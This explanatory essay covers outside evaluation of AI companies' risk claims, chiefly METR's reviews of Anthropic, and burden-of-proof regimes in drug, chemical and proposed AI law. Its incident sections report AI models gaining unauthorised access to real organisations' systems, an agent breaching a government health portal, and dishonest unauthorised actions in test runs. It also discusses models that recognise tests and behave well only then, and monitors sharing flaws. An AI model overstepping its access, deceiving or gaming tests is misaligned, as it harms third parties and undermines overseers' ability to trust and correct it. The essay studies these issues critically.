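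Mowshowitz points out that the equation is true by definition and says he doesn't know how anyone would measure its terms. Anthropic mostly estimates them in words, such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

Outsiders can test the abilities of a released model, but not those of Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release. They also can't see how Anthropic trained its models, read the logs of what the models do inside the company, or find out how often the monitoring misses something. Mowshowitz found the claims about training especially hard to judge from outside. A reader who can't see the monitoring can't tell whether the figure in the example above is $50 million or $250 million.

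### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, similar to the right Ethyl had over the Bureau of Mines' study of leaded petrol. But METR told its readers about the veto, and said that Anthropic had removed nothing and that no conclusion had changed before publication.

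METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

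Reassurance that depends on a model's limited capabilities stops working as models become more capable. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being badly misaligned and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is one in 5,000. If a more capable successor is just as likely to be misaligned but has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, the risk is one in 50. That is a hundred times higher, even if the company's safety work is as good as before.

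Better evidence that the models are aligned would help, but it is hard to get because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. In March 2026, METR gave this as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report (METR, 2026). Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of the August report and accepts that its models may notice tests more often than it believes.

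The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of a safeguard's failures could help someone get around it, but leaving them out still made the monitoring look better. Readers who knew only that some examples were missing would have had to guess whether they made the monitoring look stronger or weaker. METR could tell them which it was without publishing the examples.

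METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May on Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used its model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because its own tests, among other things, suggested that the model couldn't do this kind of research.

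In November METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same subject in the August report. METR had much better access this time.

| Review | What METR could see | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | The February report and some private material | The risk was very low, but Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this |
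| October 2026, misalignment | The internal August report | The risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited |
| November 2026, automated research | The internal August report and extensive private data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews, but to judge the next report, a listener most needs to know whether the company's method would catch a dangerous model. A company can be right that its model is safe even if its method would also have called a dangerous model safe.

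Early-warning thresholds are supposed to help with this, because they commit a company in advance to treating certain results as a warning. Anthropic had changed the wording of two of its thresholds since its previous report. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording for automated research is fine, but he expects any leading AI company to adjust a threshold when its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A threshold that a company can later rewrite is a weaker commitment than a fixed one, but it is still more than the tobacco companies offered, since they never named a finding that would change their minds.

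### How much an outside check adds

A company's "low" risk rating for its own model is weak evidence, since the company would probably give a riskier model the same rating. After hearing the rating, a listener might still see, for example, a 9% chance that the model is much riskier than "low".

Suppose a reviewer reads only the company's report. The reviewer agrees with 90% of the correct "low" ratings and 60% of the mistaken ones, because a reader can easily miss a mistake that the company missed. The reviewer's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of safety, which lowers the chance that the rating is mistaken to about 6%. If a reviewer who could also question staff, read logs and run tests still agreed with 90% of the correct ratings but only 30% of the mistaken ones, the ratio would be 3 and the chance would fall to about 3%.

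These figures are invented, and METR's real value depends on how readily it would disagree with a bad claim. It has shown that it will publish findings unwelcome to Anthropic. On the day METR's November assessment came out, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

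If Anthropic had vetoed a damning review, the public would have lost that review, but a published favourable one would be just as good evidence as before. A favourable review becomes weaker evidence if reviewers soften their criticism to avoid a veto, or if a company commissions several reviews and releases only the most favourable.

Redactions cause a different problem. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up its rivals. METR could describe the redactions in general terms, and it said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on points where competent people might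 disagree.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, argues that outsiders should have to trust evaluators as little as possible. She thinks AI companies' safety claims are currently too vague to verify or disprove, so evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Outside scientists could then form their own views and see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. She says METR came fairly close to this standard in its investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, where a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. The November assessment of Anthropic fell much further short.

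### What the checkers depend on

Amodei has compared evaluators who work inside an AI company to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that the evaluator METR is not. Bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

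Money is a less direct problem. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models for research, which it would otherwise find expensive to use. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant, part of METR's recent funding, through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

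Some people who check AI developers also have personal or professional ties to them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to work at METR, but he criticizes the industry in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), saying that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

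Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also says that Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This improves METR's evidence, but also gives METR more to lose if the relationship ends. Access had varied a good deal before then. METR received an unredacted report, written answers and interviews with staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), while the reviewers of October 2026 had only a report.

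Experience in other industries shows that checks can fail badly when the company being checked pays for them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experimenters assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-measured some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant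 that was over the limit, and the plants polluted less.

METR is better placed than the auditors under Gujarat's old system because Anthropic doesn't pay it a fee. But Anthropic chose METR, and no one repeats METR's measurements to check its findings.

METR also has reasons to overstate AI risk. Curi reports that critics have attacked some of its staff for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. METR's work also matters more if AI is dangerous. So when METR agrees that the risk is low, its agreement is somewhat stronger evidence than it would be from a group without these leanings. Its criticism of Anthropic is also stronger evidence because it relies on Anthropic for access.

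### Incidents that came out late

Test results show how a model behaves when someone is watching. Evidence of what happens when something goes wrong comes from incidents, which in 2026 the public mostly heard about when a company chose to look for them and then to disclose them.

On July 30, after the trouble at OpenAI, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some records, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else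 as serious.

METR's review helped even before it reached any conclusions, because preparing for an outside reviewer led Anthropic to recheck its own records. Mowshowitz asks how sure Anthropic can be that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model when it had missed real break-ins until events elsewhere prompted it to look.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A government that doesn't know about a breach can't look for damage, warn anyone or protect its other systems, so a delay can do harm even when the breach itself does little.

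By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In September it had also proposed a voluntary framework for reporting incidents publicly, with outside auditors for the more complex ones. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts were good but rested "only" on "their goodwill".

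Ranking companies by how many incidents they report could easily put them in the wrong order. Suppose one company has 20 incidents, detects 90% of them and publishes all those it detects. Another has 100, detects 5% and also publishes all those it detects. The first company reports 18 incidents and the second reports five. If customers and politicians punish the first company for its 18, they give both companies a reason to look less carefully.

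A company's account of its own incidents also mixes facts with interpretation, and they deserve different weights. Anthropic's admission that its models broke into other people's systems deserves more weight than its explanation, because the admission went against its interest and the victims could contradict a false account. The explanation was more convenient for the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this. Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. The misconfiguration was real, since the tests weren't supposed to be connected to the internet, but it explains only how the models could reach real systems, not why they acted as they did there.

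### Who holds the data

Researchers often can't study AI products without help from the companies that sell them, because those companies hold the records of how people use the products. Doctors didn't need the tobacco companies' help to study smoking. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that controlling nearly all the data makes technology companies harder to study than most industries, which can influence research with money but don't have that control. They compare it to a world where only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, along with persuasive legal reasons for keeping it private. Company scientists usually sign confidentiality agreements and need permission to publish.

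Owning the data also lets a company avoid creating evidence. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its apps and virtual reality headsets. They said Meta had deleted some evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Both explanations are possible, and an outsider who hasn't seen the data can't tell which is right.

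Even when companies allow studies, the easiest designs can miss slow harms. To measure the effects of social media, researchers often pay people to stop using it for a few weeks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that harms such as depression or extremism may build up over years and wouldn't disappear in a few weeks, so such a study could show little effect even if the harm were large. The 1926 study of leaded petrol had the same weakness, and so would a study of this kind on AI companions or tutors that people grow up with.

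Abdalla and Abdalla compared the tobacco companies' research committee with large technology companies' funding of universities. They argued that both industries used the money to look responsible and to influence which questions academics asked. Their draft first appeared in 2020, before ChatGPT, and was about technology companies in general.

The comparison with tobacco still fits research funding fairly well, but it fits what AI companies say about themselves much less well. The public learned decades late, through leaks and lawsuits, what the tobacco companies knew. In contrast, Anthropic revealed in its own August report that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon hadn't covered 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic's *An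 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, describes a British government test in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Anthropic risked little by disclosing some of this, because the British institute had already reported the incident in August and was publishing its own investigation alongside Anthropic's. Disclosing the gap in the filters is better evidence of honesty, since outsiders would have had trouble discovering it. Mowshowitz thought somewhat better of Anthropic after the August report because he said it had disclosed alarming things it didn't have to, but only on the assumption that it wasn't leaving out the worst.

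In another respect, the tobacco comparison understates how hard it is to check the AI industry's claims. Independent scientists could count the smokers who had died. If the main danger comes from AI systems more capable than today's, there are no harms from those systems to count yet, and outsiders have to rely much more on what the companies let them see.

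## Who should have to prove what

Even after an outside review like METR's, the evidence about an AI model is incomplete, but someone still has to decide whether the company may release it. A burden of proof is a rule for deciding such cases.

Lawyers split the burden of proof into a duty to produce evidence, such as test results, records or witnesses, and a duty to persuade, which means losing if the judge is still undecided at the end. One party often has both duties, but a law can separate them. For example, a city might require a restaurant owner to hand over her kitchen records, but still have to convince a court that the kitchen is dangerous before closing it.

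The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. An American plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The standards differ because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then by the threshold formula a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

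The burden of proof determines what happens while evidence is lacking, but it is not evidence about the risk. Suppose an untested solvent has a 10% chance of causing cancer. Under Kehoe's rule, its maker could sell it until someone proved it harmful. Under the opposite rule, the maker would have to wait until it was proved safe. The chance that it causes cancer is 10% either way. People forget this when they conclude that a product is safe because nobody has proved it harmful, or that a drug is dangerous because a regulator refused to approve it.

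### The case for putting the burden on the maker

The most common argument is that the maker imposes the risk on people who haven't agreed to it. If a man wants to burn plastic beside his neighbour's house, he should have to show that the smoke is harmless. The economist Ronald Coase objected in 1960 that protecting the neighbour also harms the man who wants the fire. This objection is stronger for drugs than for bonfires, because banning a useful drug imposes a risk on patients who never agreed to go without it. People who call for bans therefore owe some evidence too.

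The maker also knows the most about the product and can usually find out more at the lowest cost. But the party that knows the most often has the strongest reason to slant what it reports, as the funding effect shows. That is a good reason to have someone else run the tests the maker pays for, as the experimenters in Gujarat arranged for pollution audits, but not to excuse the maker from having the product tested.

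Makers may drop useful products if they have to pay for the trials, even though it seems fair to charge them because they collect the profits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create, and most of the rest goes to customers. If a medicine would be worth $1 billion to the public but only $20 million to its maker, a $30 million trial would be well worth the money for society, but the maker would drop the medicine. A government that wants such medicines may have to pay for the trials itself.

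Some harms are also irreversible. A company that waits needlessly can usually sell its product a year later, but nobody can undo a childhood spent breathing lead. Delay can do irreversible harm too, as when patients die waiting for a drug. This argument therefore works only when a mistaken release would do more lasting harm than a mistaken delay. That was true of leaded petrol and would be true of anything that risked human extinction, but it may not be true of a new drug for a fatal cancer.

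### What drug and chemical laws have cost

Under a 1938 law, American drug companies had to submit evidence of safety, but they could start selling a drug after 60 days if the FDA didn't object. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was poor and kept sending the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide injured some 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States.

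Since Congress changed the rule in 1962, a company must get the FDA's approval before selling a drug. It must show with well-controlled studies that the drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. The company has to both produce the evidence and convince the FDA, so if the evidence is missing or unconvincing, nobody may sell the drug.

The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half. The law can't account for the whole drop, because the number fell in Britain too, but some useful drugs did arrive years late. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in the United States, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol also damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975, so both sides of the argument can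 cite it.

The stricter burden still misses some dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found extra heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Congress put the burden of proof for industrial chemicals on the government. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without new tests. The EPA could usually order a company to test a chemical only after showing that it might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard to show without the tests. In more than thirty years, the EPA required tests on only about 200 of these chemicals and restricted five, including asbestos. A court struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, partly because the agency hadn't shown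 that a ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the danger.

The European Union chose a different default in 2007, under the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it with safety data, and must supply more data for larger amounts. Companies therefore have to produce the evidence, but the authorities must still show an unacceptable risk before restricting most registered chemicals. Companies had until 2018 to register some existing chemicals, and German government scientists have found required data missing from many files.

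Congress reformed the American law in 2016. The EPA must now reach a finding on each new chemical before it goes on sale, can order tests more easily, and no longer has to choose the least burdensome rule. The 2024 ban on chrysotile asbestos was the first ban the agency completed under the new law. But Congress's auditors reported in 2023 that the agency had finished fewer than 10% of its reviews of new chemicals on time.

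| Regime | What happens when data are missing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs since 1962 | Nobody may sell the drug | Patients wait for good drugs |
| US chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | The chemical usually stays on sale | Harm can go unnoticed for decades |
| EU chemicals since 2007 | Nobody may sell the chemical | Companies pay for tests, and weak files slip through |
| US chemicals since 2016 | New chemicals wait, but old ones stay on sale | New products wait, and old dangers last longer |

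Whether it costs more to require proof of safety before sale or to allow sales until someone proves harm depends partly on how long a danger would go unnoticed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new products are harmful, and a three-year test would catch all of them. If each harmless product brings $10 million of benefit a year, making all 1,000 wait costs $27 billion. If each harmful product does $20 million of damage a year, selling first costs less, at $20 billion, if people notice the harm within ten years. It costs $80 billion if they take 40 years, as they did with lead. Selling first can also lengthen the delay, because a company that can sell until someone proves harm has little reason to look for it.

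### The precautionary principle

Many people who want the maker to carry the burden of proof appeal to the precautionary principle, but they use the term for two different ideas. The weak form comes from the declaration governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. It says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. This rules out Kehoe's demand for proof before any action, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough or who must supply it.

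In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners agreed on a stronger form of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the causes aren't fully established, and said that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. It would block a nuclear power station because the reactor might melt down, the coal plant that would replace it because the smoke kills people, and going without electricity because that threatens health too. He thinks the principle seems to guide decisions only because people notice some of these dangers and overlook the others.

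The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by limiting when the principle applies. He would choose the option with the least bad worst case only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and face outcomes they could not accept. The threats must also be realistic, not merely imaginable. These conditions block Sunstein's paradox in many cases, because few choices meet them all. It is disputable whether decisions about AI do. The odds are unreliable and extinction is unacceptable, but a dying patient who hopes AI will find a cure cares a great deal about the gains.

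In his 2014 book on the precautionary principle, the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed that if a plausible risk of a certain kind of harm is enough to justify a measure, the measure must not plausibly lead to the same kind of harm. Among the measures that pass this test, society should pick the least costly. Suppose a government delays an AI model by six months for testing because the model could plausibly cause human extinction. The delay passes unless it, too, could plausibly lead to extinction. If the government instead treated a plausible risk of a million deaths as enough to justify a delay, the delay might fail, since a very capable model might have saved that many people. A permanent ban would be less likely to pass than a short delay.

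Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophic risks, so the dispute is mostly about Wingspread's word "whenever" and much less about whether to take precautions against a plausible catastrophe before anyone has proved it will happen.

### The argument over "evidence-based" AI policy

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI developers to assess their models and add safeguards before release. Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted regulation grounded in "empirical evidence and science". Soon afterwards Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that policies that commit governments heavily should require a high standard of evidence for the risk. They also called for research on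 marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that the evidence won't arrive by itself, because companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent, as when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after nine successful missions.

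Their remedy depends on the difference between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what a company may do, such as by banning a food ingredient, while process rules limit how the company does it, such as by requiring it to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of new models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one.

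They also explain why companies may prefer not to know about dangers. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because a company can lose a lawsuit years later over an engineer's worried email. If every developer had to document its risks, and courts could compare developers' records, keeping no records would no longer be the safe choice.

Some of their other arguments are weaker. They print three unattributed quotations urging delay, one about AI and two from past disputes over tobacco and climate, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations are uncomfortably similar, but people also asked for more evidence about breast implants, and they were right to. They also point out that five of the article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company affiliations that it didn't disclose. Readers should have known this, but it doesn't refute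 an argument that anyone can check.

The two sides have since moved closer together. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, counts predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened, and recommends policies that generate more evidence. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence should justify stopping a release. A high standard makes sense when the policy is costly and hard to reverse. But the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to justify holding back, so a single high standard for every risk would be too strict for the worst ones.

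### What AI developers must show before release

California followed the veto with a lighter law, SB 53, in 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also report severe incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't comply, according to TechBriefly (2025). The sponsor said the bill moved away from liability and toward transparency, eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports. The law therefore requires developers to produce evidence about risk, but not to convince anyone that a model is safe enough to release. A developer could publish an alarming assessment, follow its own framework, and still release the model.

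New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires much the same. The legislature's first version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. Illinois's SB 315 adds mandatory outside audits, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to a duty to persuade. By signing it, developers of the most capable models promise to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, to release a model only if it meets them, and to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it does. The code is voluntary, but it is one way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Its main weakness is that developers write their own criteria, though the AI Office can question them. CSIS's *Toward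 a Federal Framework* finds that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Leading AI executives instead signed a safety accord with Trump on September 29. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

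Three bills would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The table adds details of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which covers the July version.

| Rule or proposal | What the developer must show before release | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A published framework and risk report | Nobody, if the developer follows the law |
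| EU code and AI Act | That the risk is acceptable by the developer's own criteria | The European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | A published report; the largest developers also need continuing outside assessment | The Commerce Secretary, who must justify an emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Enough to win approval | A new regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | That the model meets government standards, in tests by government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary |

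The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills show how much it matters who has to prove their case. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the government could suspend a model only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have to justify the order at a hearing. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the model would stay on sale. MONITOR would keep a model off the market unless it was approved, as is done with new drugs.

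SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. That sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants developers to show that "they've done their homework" before wide use (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, which would expose them to more of the downside. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem.

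Meanwhile the government has been stopping releases without any such law. In June 2026 it used export controls to effectively make Anthropic withdraw a model from the public, and the Institute for Law & AI called the result a "de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress recounts that OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the launch of another model to selected partners until officials cleared it in July. Developers in this position must persuade officials without a published standard of proof, so they can't know in advance what evidence would be enough, and the public can't tell whether officials asked for too much or too little.

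### What the companies are asking for

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks for common tests, independent assessment and incident reports, and says developers should have to show that their safeguards against misaligned behaviour work. Days later, OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, the first time it had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

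OpenAI's request for mandatory safety rules goes against its interest in some ways, since tests cost money and could delay a launch. But Stanciuc (2026) observes in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's earlier blueprint for federal rules described the override of state laws in far more detail than the test methods, risk thresholds and assessors. A developer could comfortably support compulsory testing if it expected the tests to be vague and the stricter state laws to be overridden.

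Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would let the government block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluator's independence, but that is hard to guarantee, as the experience of the credit rating agencies showed.

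Thresholds of this size are common in American proposals, and they make sense for a power as drastic as blocking a release. But the July version of FRONTIER counts deaths and damage in a single incident, so a product that did a little harm to each of millions of people over many years, as leaded petrol did, might never reach the threshold. A threshold for harm also doesn't specify how probable the harm has to be. A 10% chance of 60 deaths and a one in a billion chance of 60 deaths are both risks of more than 50 deaths, but only the first would justify much delay.

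FRONTIER's July version partly addresses this by having assessors judge whether a developer's safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is close to the threshold formula with everyone's gains and losses included. The developer would presumably supply many of the benefit figures, so the assessor would need to check those too.

### Can anyone prove a negative?

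Developers can often show that a model's risk is below a stated limit. They sometimes object that they can't prove their models are safe because nobody can prove a negative. That is false as a general claim, since anyone can prove that 8,633 isn't prime or that there is no elephant in the kitchen. No finite number of tests can show that a risk is exactly zero, but regulators rarely need it to be.

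If a system passes $n$ independent, realistic tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Running 3,000 tests without a failure supports the claim that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses. To support a limit of one in a million, a developer would need three million such tests. That may be possible for a chatbot's everyday mistakes, but nobody can run three million trials of whether an AI system would seize power if it had the chance. This calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which fails if a model can recognise a test.

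Aircraft makers face a similar problem. Under American guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by test flights alone would take one aircraft about 340,000 years, so engineers instead build in backups and calculate the risk. If an aircraft has three hydraulic systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, provided the failures are independent. In 1989, an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and its fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. More than 100 people died.

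Anthropic has proposed a testing regime for AI modelled on aviation's. Aviation regulators can demand strong evidence of safety because engineers understand how aircraft fail and investigators have studied thousands of crashes. AI developers have much less knowledge of this kind, and their safeguards may not be independent of one another. For example, a company might use one copy of a model to monitor another, and both might have the same flaw.

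So the objection defeats a demand for proof of zero risk, but not a demand for evidence that the risk is below a stated limit. If a developer can't supply that evidence for a system that could kill millions, it's because nobody knows enough, and that doesn't make the system safer. People who warn of a catastrophe can't prove that it will happen either. If they had to prove it before anyone acted, and nobody would survive the catastrophe, they could never do so in time.

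### A burden that rises with the possible harm

A law can require stronger evidence for products that could do more harm, rather than set one standard for every product. Suppose a product would bring $100 million in benefits and, before any tests, has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The threshold formula gives the highest acceptable risk, and Bayes' rule gives how strong the evidence must be to bring the risk down to that level.

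| Loss if the product is dangerous | Highest acceptable risk | Evidence needed in favour of safety |
|---|---|---|
| $900 million | 10% | None |
| $9.9 billion | 1% | 11 to 1 |
| $99.9 billion | 0.1% | 111 to 1 |

If independent studies were as informative as the drug trials described earlier, the product in the third row would need five favourable results. Most products could do much less damage than any in the table and would need no special evidence, so putting the burden on makers would not stop everything.

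Regulators already vary, roughly, how much evidence they require. The EU asks for more data on chemicals that companies sell in larger amounts, and the FDA can accept weaker evidence at first for drugs that treat serious diseases. For AI, the hard part is judging the possible harm before anyone has tested the model. A developer has a reason to understate its model's abilities, so lawmakers set thresholds using stand-ins such as the amount of computing used in training. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommend revising them as the technology changes. Casper and colleagues defend them for process rules, because a mistake there usually means only some extra paperwork for a company.

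The July version of FRONTIER bases some of a developer's duties on its finances. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it, but only a developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years needs continuing outside assessment. A company that spent $900 million on a model would only have to publish the report and give notice of any serious incidents, even if the model were just as dangerous to the public.

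### Who gains if only large firms can comply?

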